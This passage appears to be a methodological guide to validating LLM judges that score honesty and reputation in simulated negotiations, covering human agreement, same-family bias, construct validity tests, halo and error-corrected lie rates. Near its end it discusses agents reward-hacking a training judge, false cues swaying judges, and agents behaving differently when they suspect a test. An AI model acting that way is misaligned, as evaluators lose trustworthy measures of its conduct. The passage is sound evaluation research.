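The judge's 0.755 was measured against an easier target than the annotators' 0.64. The judge was compared with an average of two people, which is less noisy than either of them, while each annotator was compared with just one other person. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 finds lies better than a person does. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports the same problem in tasks such as summarising code, where comparing a judge with the pooled label of human raters who disagree often makes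 the judge appear to match or beat them.

The last row of the table multiplies the judge's correlation by √((1 + *r*)/2) so that it can be compared fairly with the correlation between two annotators. On lies, GPT-5 agrees with an annotator about as well as a second annotator would (0.68 against 0.64). On reputation, GPT-5.2 agrees less well than a second annotator would (0.68 against 0.76).

### Judges and their own model families

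A judge can recognise its own family's style even when the models' names are hidden. *PieArena* tested for this by comparing each judge's scores for its own family with the other judges' scores for the same side of the same transcript, after adjusting for how severe each judge was in general.

| Judge and agent both from | Reputation, points out of 100 | Lies per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +1.3 | +6.3 |
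| Grok | +0.2 | −7.8 |
| Gemini | +1.0 | +0.5 (may be chance) |
| Claude | −1.3 | −3.4 |

The judges did not generally favour models from their own family. GPT judges were harder on GPT models over lies and slightly kinder about their reputation, and Claude judges did the reverse. *PieArena* calls the effects small, which seems right for reputation, but the effects on lies are less trivial. GPT-5.2's published rate is about 33.9 lies per 100 messages and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is about 31.7. GPT-5 counted the lies, so subtracting 6.3 from GPT-5.2's rate as a rough adjustment would put it below Claude's.

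*PieArena* also removed every same-family score and ranked its 13 models again. The new rankings correlated with the old at 0.96 for reputation and 0.95 for lies, and no model moved more than two places. This suggests that same-family scores have little effect on the panel's rankings, since at most two of the eight judges belong to any one family. It is weaker evidence about the published lie rates, which come from GPT-5 alone. A more direct test of those rates would compare GPT-5's ranking with one from the six judges outside its family.

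### Rubric scoring of other agents

Two larger studies from 2026 tested judges on records of agents at work. Like negotiation transcripts, these records are long, and the evidence for a score can be anywhere in them.

In *Agent-ValueBench*, three psychologists and a judge each applied the same rubrics to 100 records, scoring every item 0, 1 or 2. The judge and the psychologists gave the same score on 91.8% of 1,080 items. After Dong and colleagues combined the items into scores from 0 to 10, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the psychologists' average and differed from it by an average of 0.44 points.

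In the most common disagreement, the human raters gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2, so the judge sometimes gave full marks for partial success. Errors in one direction add up when items are combined. On a ten-item checklist, each such error raises the total by 5% of the maximum.

Different instructions may explain part of the bias. The psychologists' scoring sheet included a rule to give the lower defensible score when the evidence was ambiguous, and the judge's printed prompt does not. Adding the rule to the prompt might therefore remove some of the bias.

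Peng and colleagues built a test called RuverBench from 2,458 yes/no checks on AI-written research reports and on records of coding agents. Two groups of people labelled every check independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.808). The researchers settled the disagreements by re-examining the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per check.

Peng and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true passes that the judge passes and the share of true failures that it fails. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because the coding agents had passed 83% of their checks. A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore have a plain accuracy of 83%, but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

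| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges are close to the human average. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 did better than one group of people (86.2%) and worse than the other (94.8%). The comparison slightly favours the people, because the final labels came from reconciling their own answers.

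The judges' two main faults were accepting partial evidence as enough, as in *Agent-ValueBench*, and adding requirements that the rubric didn't contain. Which fault a judge had depended on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents and lenient with research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient with coding agents and strict about facts and formatting in reports. A team that chose GPT-5.4 for its strictness with coding agents could find it lenient with job candidates.

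Asking a judge to be stricter had unpredictable results. On the coding records, a prompt that required explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

The three strongest judges also made mostly different mistakes, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding. A vote among different judges might therefore correct errors that one judge makes every time. Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by the same judge, which helped up to about three to five votes and very little after that.

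Courtesy and reciprocity will probably be harder to judge than these checks. The researchers removed criteria that depended on subjective preference or that nobody could verify from the record.

### The offset that a correlation hides

A correlation is unaffected if the judge's scores differ from the raters' by a constant amount or a constant positive factor. If annotators count 1, 2 and 4 lies in three transcripts and the judge counts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect even though the judge's lie rate is double theirs. *PieArena* publishes lie rates but validates them only with correlations, so its rankings are better supported than its rates.

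The average signed difference between the two scores (judge minus human), reported both overall and at each score level, would fill the gap. The averages by level show whether the judge is more lenient with stubborn candidates than with flexible ones. If it is, a single correction for all scores won't work. Changing the rubric or correcting each level separately would suit that case better, and testing on the held-out transcripts can show whether the change worked.

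### When raters disagree for good reasons

Human raters may disagree without either being wrong, although the discussion so far has treated all disagreement between them as error. Some disagreements arise because a tired rater misses an offer, which a second reading fixes, or because the rubric is unclear, which an added sentence fixes. But one careful rater may find a manager's "no, that's far too low" refreshingly direct while another finds it rude, and there may be no fact that settles who is right.

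*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers reduce such disagreement to one "correct" label. It distinguishes forced-choice ratings, where the rater has to pick one answer, from response-set ratings, where the rater marks every answer they consider reasonable.

Forcing raters and judges to choose one answer can make the wrong judge look better. Suppose every rater thinks "polite" and "rude" are both reasonable answers for 100 borderline remarks by managers. When they have to choose one, the raters choose "polite" for 80 of the remarks. Judge A also accepts both answers for every remark, but chooses "rude" when only one is allowed, so it agrees with the raters only 20% of the time. Judge B accepts only "polite" and agrees with them 80% of the time. A standard validation would choose judge B,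 even though judge A matches the raters on which answers are reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. Standard validation selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they chose by taking the ambiguity into account.

In a negotiation study, raters could mark every score they would defend, at least on a subsample of transcripts. For yes/no items, they could have an "either" option. The researcher can then count how often the judge's score is one that most raters accept. Reporting the judge's agreement separately for transcripts on which the raters agreed and those on which they split also helps. If the judge disagrees with the raters where they agreed with each other, it is making mistakes. If it differs from the majority only where they split, the researcher should report the split and avoid conclusions that depend on which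 side is right.

### Whether the judge can replace a rater

Correlations and kappas require an arbitrary cut-off for acceptable agreement. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead proposes a test of whether the researcher would do at least as well with the judge as with another human rater. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the judge or the omitted rater agrees more closely with the remaining raters.

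Suppose three raters give a candidate a 3, a 4 and a 5 for flexibility, and the judge gives a 4. Leaving out the first rater, the remaining scores are 4 and 5. The judge's 4 is closer to them than the first rater's 3, so the judge wins. It also beats the rater who gave the 5, because its 4 is closer to the remaining 3 and 4. It ties with the rater who gave the 4, and a tie counts as a success for both.

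The judge's share is how often it did at least as well as a given rater over the whole sample, and the rater's share is how often the rater did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus ε, an allowance for the extra cost of human work. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters after a correction for running several tests at once.

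The value of ε can decide the outcome. If the judge does at least as well on 80 of 100 transcripts and the rater on 75, the difference could easily be due to chance when ε is 0 (*t* = −0.74). When ε is 0.1, the same data give *t* = −2.23 and the judge beats that rater. The researcher should therefore fix ε before seeing any scores.

At least one judge passed the test on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, but they had six models and four prompting methods to choose from. The test also favors judges that agree with the group, so a judge that catches a subtle lie all three raters missed will score lower than each of them on that transcript.

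*PieArena*'s two annotators would be too few for this test. It is also a problem that in many studies different people rate different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) handles this second problem by repeatedly drawing a small panel of human scores for each item, replacing one of them with the judge's score, and checking that agreement within the panel doesn't get meaningfully worse. About 100 items are often enough. On real datasets, language models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

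### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A judge doesn't have to be perfect if the researcher knows how often it errs. Suppose it flags 40% of hiring transcripts as containing a lie by the candidate. Human checks show that it flags 80% of the transcripts that do contain one (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the honest ones alone (its specificity). The flagged share is then a mixture of real lies and false alarms:

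flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model judges:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 40% of all transcripts, including 80% of those that contain a lie, and correctly passes 90% of the honest ones. The estimated share that contain a lie is then (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%. In 1,000 transcripts, about 429 contain a lie, and the judge flags 343 of them. It also flags 57 of the 571 honest ones, for a total of 400.

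The correction also changes comparisons between agents. If the judge flags 40% of agent X's transcripts and 30% of agent Y's, the corrected rates are 43% and 29%, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 14.

The 43% is less certain than it looks, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for this, and a way to divide the human checks between positive and negative cases so that the interval is shorter. The usual approximation for the standard error is:

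√( *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *t*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ ) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

In this formula, *f* is the flagged share among *n* judged transcripts, *t* is the corrected rate, *a* is the sensitivity, *b* is the specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of human-checked transcripts with and without a lie. The divisor matters most because a smaller divisor magnifies any change in the flagged share. In the example it is 0.70, so one extra percentage point of flagged transcripts moves the result by 1.4 points. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the divisor is 0.10, and one extra point moves the result by 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is this small.

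The same paper considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

true rate = human rate in the checked sample + λ × (flagged share in all transcripts − flagged share in the checked sample)

If people find lies in 45% of a random sample, and the judge flags 42% of that sample and 40% overall, then with λ = 1 the estimate is 45 + (40 − 42) = 43%. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets a λ near 0 and has little effect on the estimate.

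For the running example, with a random 100 transcripts checked by people, the approximate 95% margins are:

| Method | 500 other transcripts judged | 5,000 other transcripts judged |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.7 points | ±9.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±11.5 points | ±9.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.4 points | ±6.9 points |

With 500 judged transcripts, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the 100 human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to measure the judge's errors and not to estimate directly how common lies are. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the human-checked transcripts are a random sample from the study itself.

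The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the checked transcripts come from somewhere else, such as a pilot with other agents, or when the researcher oversampled liars. But oversampling transcripts that the *judge* flagged makes the estimated sensitivity too high and the estimated specificity too low unless the researcher reweights the sample.

The formulas assume independent transcripts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI reviews of scientific papers, shows how to drop that assumption. GPT-5.4 judged whether two items from different reviewers were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 human-checked pairs. Because pairs from the same paper resemble one another, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew a new sensitivity and specificity each time, and took the middle 95% of the corrected rates. For negotiations,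 a researcher would resample whole episodes, or whole scenarios if there are enough.

Using the same correction for every agent also assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them. *PieArena* gives reason to doubt this because it reports own-family effects. If the judge catches 80% of X's lies but only 65% of Y's, Y's corrected rate is 36%, not 29%, and the gap between the two agents shrinks by more than half. The only way to find out whether the judge's error rates differ between agents is to check some transcripts from each.

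## Testing whether the score measures what it names

Comparing a judge's scores with people's only helps if the people are scoring the right thing. Suppose a candidate lies about its rival offer in a warm, well-organised message. The human raters and the judge may both like the message and give it a 4 for honesty. The score is wrong, even though the judge repeats it on every run and agrees with the raters. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and judges.

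The scoring procedure can also create a finding by itself. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) began as a study of how 12 language models fail at reasoning problems. The models seemed to fail mainly by noticing a necessary part of the problem, then dropping or misusing it. But about half of the failures fitted more than one type, and the classifier gave each failure only one label, even though the choice of label depended on the order of the classifier's tests. Swapping two tests changed the most common type for 11 of the 12 models. A study that assigns one cause to each failed negotiation, such as stubbornness or mistrust, could easily make the same mistake.

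### Construct validity

A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it names. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

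In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate the concept being measured from the tool that measures it. To score honesty, researchers start with everything people mean by the word, narrow that to an explicit definition, build a rubric and judge to apply the definition, and then produce scores. *PieArena*'s definition of a lie probably excludes false claims about priorities, so a better judge wouldn't catch them. But if the judge misses a false claim about a budget, the error is the judge's, because the definition covers such claims.

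Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence. For an honesty score in the hiring scenario, they raise these questions:

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the rubric and scores look reasonable to an experienced recruiter? |
| Content validity | Does the rubric cover misleading omissions as well as false statements? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with another tested measure of honesty? |
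| Discriminant validity | Do the scores differ from courtesy scores? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do candidates who were told to bluff get lower scores? |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict whether a candidate breaks a promise later? |
| Consequential validity | What happens if companies choose agents by this score? |

Four tests on the hiring scenario can answer several of these questions.

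### Planting one fault

In one transcript, the candidate truthfully says, "I have another offer, but we haven't agreed on a salary." An edited copy changes only that sentence, replacing it with the false claim, "I have another offer, and they've agreed to $120,000." The honesty score should fall. The researcher has to make the edit where the manager's reply makes sense after either sentence.

A language model can write the edits, but someone has to check them. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to add flaws to good answers and explain each one. The researchers read a quarter of the results in each category and revised the instructions until they were satisfied. They also made edits that should not change the score.

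*MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing judges, reports three rates that suit this test: how often the judgment changes when the same text is judged again, how often it changes after an edit that keeps the meaning, and how often it moves in the right direction after an edit that makes the text worse. The first rate shows how many of the score drops after a worsening edit could be due to chance.

The planted lies should vary in type and position, because a judge may catch an invented salary but miss a misleading omission, or catch a lie in the last message but miss one in the third.

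### Changing the salary but not the conduct

Suppose the candidate proposes $115,000 and July 1. In one copy of the transcript, the manager agrees, and in the other, the manager answers with a final offer of $105,000 and July 1. The candidate gives the same reply in both copies, "Thank you, I accept," but earns 5,700 points in the first and 2,700 in the second.

Its honesty and courtesy scores should therefore be the same, as long as it never claimed a minimum salary. If the better deal gets the better score, the outcome has influenced how the judge scored the conduct. The same pair can't be used to test reciprocity, because accepting $10,000 less is a concession.

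Judges have made a similar error on exams. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that one of 26 judges grading Thai bar-exam essays put an answer in the upper band whenever its conclusion was correct, however poor the reasoning. Another gave low marks whenever the reasoning omitted a decisive citation, even if the conclusion was correct.

### Making the messages longer or warmer

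The researcher can also rewrite the candidate's messages to be longer or friendlier without changing any offer or factual claim. Neither change should affect the scores for honesty or start date flexibility. Extra warmth may properly raise a courtesy score, but extra length shouldn't.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no length bias when judges graded exam answers with a rubric, and nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from including the official answer. Courtesy has no official answer, so that result may not carry over to courtesy scores.

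Combining warmth with a planted lie is more informative than testing either alone. Here are invented honesty scores for four versions of one transcript:

| | True claim | False claim | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt candidate | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Warm candidate | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

Warmth adds only 0.2 points when the candidate is honest, but it cancels more than half of the penalty for lying. A study that used this judge would score warm liars too high, and testing warmth only on honest transcripts would not reveal this.

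### Giving agents different instructions

The last of the four tests uses new negotiations. The researcher tells one group of candidates never to say anything false, a second to bluff about the rival offer, and a third to be friendly. A control group gets none of these instructions. If the score measures honesty, the bluffing group should score lowest, and the friendly group should score about the same as the control group.

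If the judge reads the candidates' private instructions, the researcher has to remove the line about bluffing first. Otherwise the judge can score the instruction instead of the conduct. Someone should also read a sample of transcripts to check that the candidates followed their instructions. Asking the candidates to describe themselves isn't a good substitute. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' descriptions of their own traits and human ratings of their behaviour.

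This test is fairly easy to pass, because instructions like these tend to produce exaggerated behaviour. A judge may be able to tell an agent that lies persistently from one that is scrupulously honest, but still be unable to rank two ordinary agents.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

A researcher who sees the results first can explain away almost any of them, so the limits should come before the tests. For a study that needs to detect a gap of half a point between agents, they could be:

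| Test | The honesty score fails if |
|---|---|
| Planted lie | It falls in fewer than 80% of pairs |
| Different salary | The average shift could plausibly exceed 0.25 points |
| Longer or warmer messages | The average shift could plausibly exceed 0.25 points, or warmth hides a planted lie |
| Different instructions | The bluffing group averages less than 1 point below the truthful group, or the friendly group could plausibly differ from the control group by more than 0.25 |

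"Could plausibly exceed" means the 95% interval around the average shift extends beyond ±0.25. Looking only for a statistically significant shift would favor small studies, because they rarely find one.

The strict version needs more transcripts. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8, 60 pairs give a margin of ±0.20. An unbiased judge would then pass only about 35% of the time, because chance often moves the average difference more than 0.05 from zero. With 200 pairs, the margin is ±0.11 and the same judge passes about 99% of the time.

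### Testing for halo

The simplest test for halo is to correlate the dimension scores across transcripts. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, told four judges to score chat answers on five criteria and not to mix them. The rank correlations between most criteria were still above 0.93. Those judges are old now, but the result shows that telling a judge to keep dimensions separate may not work.

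Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scores, called factors, that could explain such correlations. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied it to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found that the scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same factor, while those for conciseness and safety did not. If the honesty, reciprocity and courtesy scores in a hiring study all depended strongly on one factor, there would be little reason to report them as three findings.

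If a rubric includes an overall score as well as a score for each criterion, the researcher can test how much of the variation in the overall score the criterion scores explain. Feuer and colleagues found that the criterion scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. The unexplained variation apparently came from something the rubric didn't mention, or from a way of combining the criteria that the analysis couldn't detect.

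High correlations between trait scores alone don't prove halo, since an honest candidate may also be courteous. Sunkavalli's measure allows for this, but the same human raters showed much more halo under one calibration method than under another.

Planted faults avoid this problem. A planted lie should lower only the honesty score, and a planted rude remark only the courtesy score. If one lie lowers honesty by 1.5 points and courtesy by 1.0, the drop in courtesy can't come from real differences between candidates, because the candidate is the same. It comes from halo, unless lying also counts as discourteous under the rubric.

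*PieArena* reports only the average of its five reputation scores, not the correlations between them, so readers can't tell whether the judge followed the rule against basing them all on a single overall impression. Even low correlations wouldn't show that it did, because the judge is also told that scores should differ across dimensions unless the evidence supports similarity. It could follow that instruction by varying the five scores around one overall impression.

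### Comparing scores with outcomes

*PieArena* used a regression to compare the gap between the two sides' judged scores with how they divided the pie, across 3,270 multi-issue deals that beat both sides' BATNAs. The regression adjusts for the scenario, which models were negotiating, and whether they had an added program that tracked offers and planned each move.

| Gap between the two sides | Size of one standard deviation | Change in share of the pie |
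|---|---|---|
| Lie rate | 57.5 lies per 100 messages | +1.86 percentage points |
| Reputation | 7.8 points out of 100 | −1.77 percentage points |

So the side that lied more tended to get slightly more, and the side with the better reputation tended to get slightly less. This fits the common view that bluffing can help a negotiator and generosity can hurt. But the reputation judge may have given some agents lower scores simply for winning by a lot, because its input included how each negotiation ended and its rubric penalises "exploitative terms".

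The relationship reverses when we compare whole models. *PieArena* publishes averages for its 13 models, and without the planning program, models with better reputations tend to win larger shares (a rank correlation of about 0.7). The regression removes lasting differences between models, so it tests whether a given model wins less in the episodes where it behaves better, while the averages show whether models that behave better win more overall. Both patterns could hold if a capable model is more considerate and bargains better than its rivals, but still gives up some of its share with each generous act. A single correlation between reputation and outcomes could therefore have either sign.

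More worryingly, the same averages show that models with better reputations also lie more, again with a rank correlation of about 0.7. With 13 models, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.3 to 0.9, but it excludes zero. With the planning program, the correlation is about 0.5.

This is odd for a score that includes integrity. One likely reason is that a judge without the private instructions mistakes a smooth lie about a budget for honesty. Capable models may also be both pleasant and good at bluffing. Whatever the cause, this reputation score is not a reliable way to choose an honest agent.

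The MIT competition offers a cleaner comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score warmth and dominance from the agents' written instructions, so the deals couldn't influence the scores. Software counted expressions of gratitude in the transcripts, and the counts rose with the warmth score (a correlation of 0.67). This is good evidence that the warmth score captures something about how the agents behaved. The human check is weaker evidence because it used one author's ratings of some of the instructions.

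The scores also predicted outcomes as research on human bargaining would suggest. Warm agents, for example, reached deals more often. When a negotiation ended in a deal, dominant agents earned more points for themselves but created less value with the other side.

Such predictions depend on the situation. *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh's article on the published study, reports study co-author Jared Curhan's caveat that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly it is treated. The warmth score could be sound even if warmth didn't predict deals in that kind of scenario.

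A correlation with outcomes supports a score if the researcher predicted it beforehand and the judge couldn't see the outcome. If the judge saw it, the researcher can remove the final terms and closing messages and have the transcripts scored again. Suppose the correlation between honesty scores and salary is 0.4 when the judge sees the endings and 0.1 when it doesn't. The judge was probably rewarding good deals, though removing the endings can also remove real evidence about honesty, such as a broken promise. The pairs with different salaries avoid this problem.

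### Training agents on the score

The tests so far assume that agents aren't optimizing for the judge's scores, but training can make them do so. *Sotopia-RL* describes a method that turns feedback on whole SOTOPIA episodes into rewards on several dimensions for individual messages, then trains agents on those rewards. The trained agents scored 7.17 out of 10 for goal completion on the hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set.

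According to *Sotopia-RL*, using several dimensions reduces reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward without getting better at the task. That makes sense if the dimensions are distinct, since padding every message with compliments might raise a relationship score but not a knowledge score. Using several dimensions would help much less if a halo effect made all the scores rise together.

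An agent could also learn the judge's preferences by accident. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, favour longer responses. Training an agent on such a score would encourage it to write more, whether or not the extra words helped it negotiate. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a university blog post about search systems, argues that an LLM judge's evaluation loses its meaning once systems learn to imitate the judge.

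To check for this, a researcher can keep a second judge, with its own rubric, out of training. If honesty rises from 3.1 to 4.2 according to the training judge but only from 3.1 to 3.3 according to human raters and the second judge, most of the gain is probably an artefact. For salary, the researcher can check against the points table. The researcher should also repeat the planted-fault tests on the trained agents' transcripts, because a judge that caught clumsy lies before training may miss the lies that remain afterwards. Text in a transcript can sway a judge even without training, and *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that false cues could do so even when the judge could check the evidence itself.

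### From the simulation to other settings

A model's honesty in one kind of simulated negotiation may not predict its honesty even in another kind. *PieArena* reports each model's lie rate for haggling over a price and for negotiating several issues. Across the 13 models without the planning program, the two rates have a rank correlation of about 0.2, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.7. Gemini 3 Pro had the fourth-lowest lie rate when haggling and the highest when negotiating several issues. A claim that one model is "more honest" therefore needs evidence from more than one kind of scenario.

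Evidence on more realistic settings comes from subjects other than negotiation. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, compared test scores with behaviour in a realistic setting. The median correlation was 0.65 for scores from open-ended answers, though the 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.91, and 0.01 for scores from fixed-option questions. This is mildly encouraging because a negotiation transcript is closer to an open-ended answer, but the result may not hold for bargaining.

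Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. The hiring scenario would be easy to recognise as a test because it has a points table with round numbers and orders agents never to reveal their points. A researcher can measure the effect by running the scenario both in its original form and as a realistic email exchange, with the same facts and incentives. The judge should see both sets of transcripts in the same format, so that the email format doesn't directly affect its scores. If candidates lie in 10% of the plain episodes and 25% of the realistic ones, the 10% is a poor guide to how they would behave when using a company's email.
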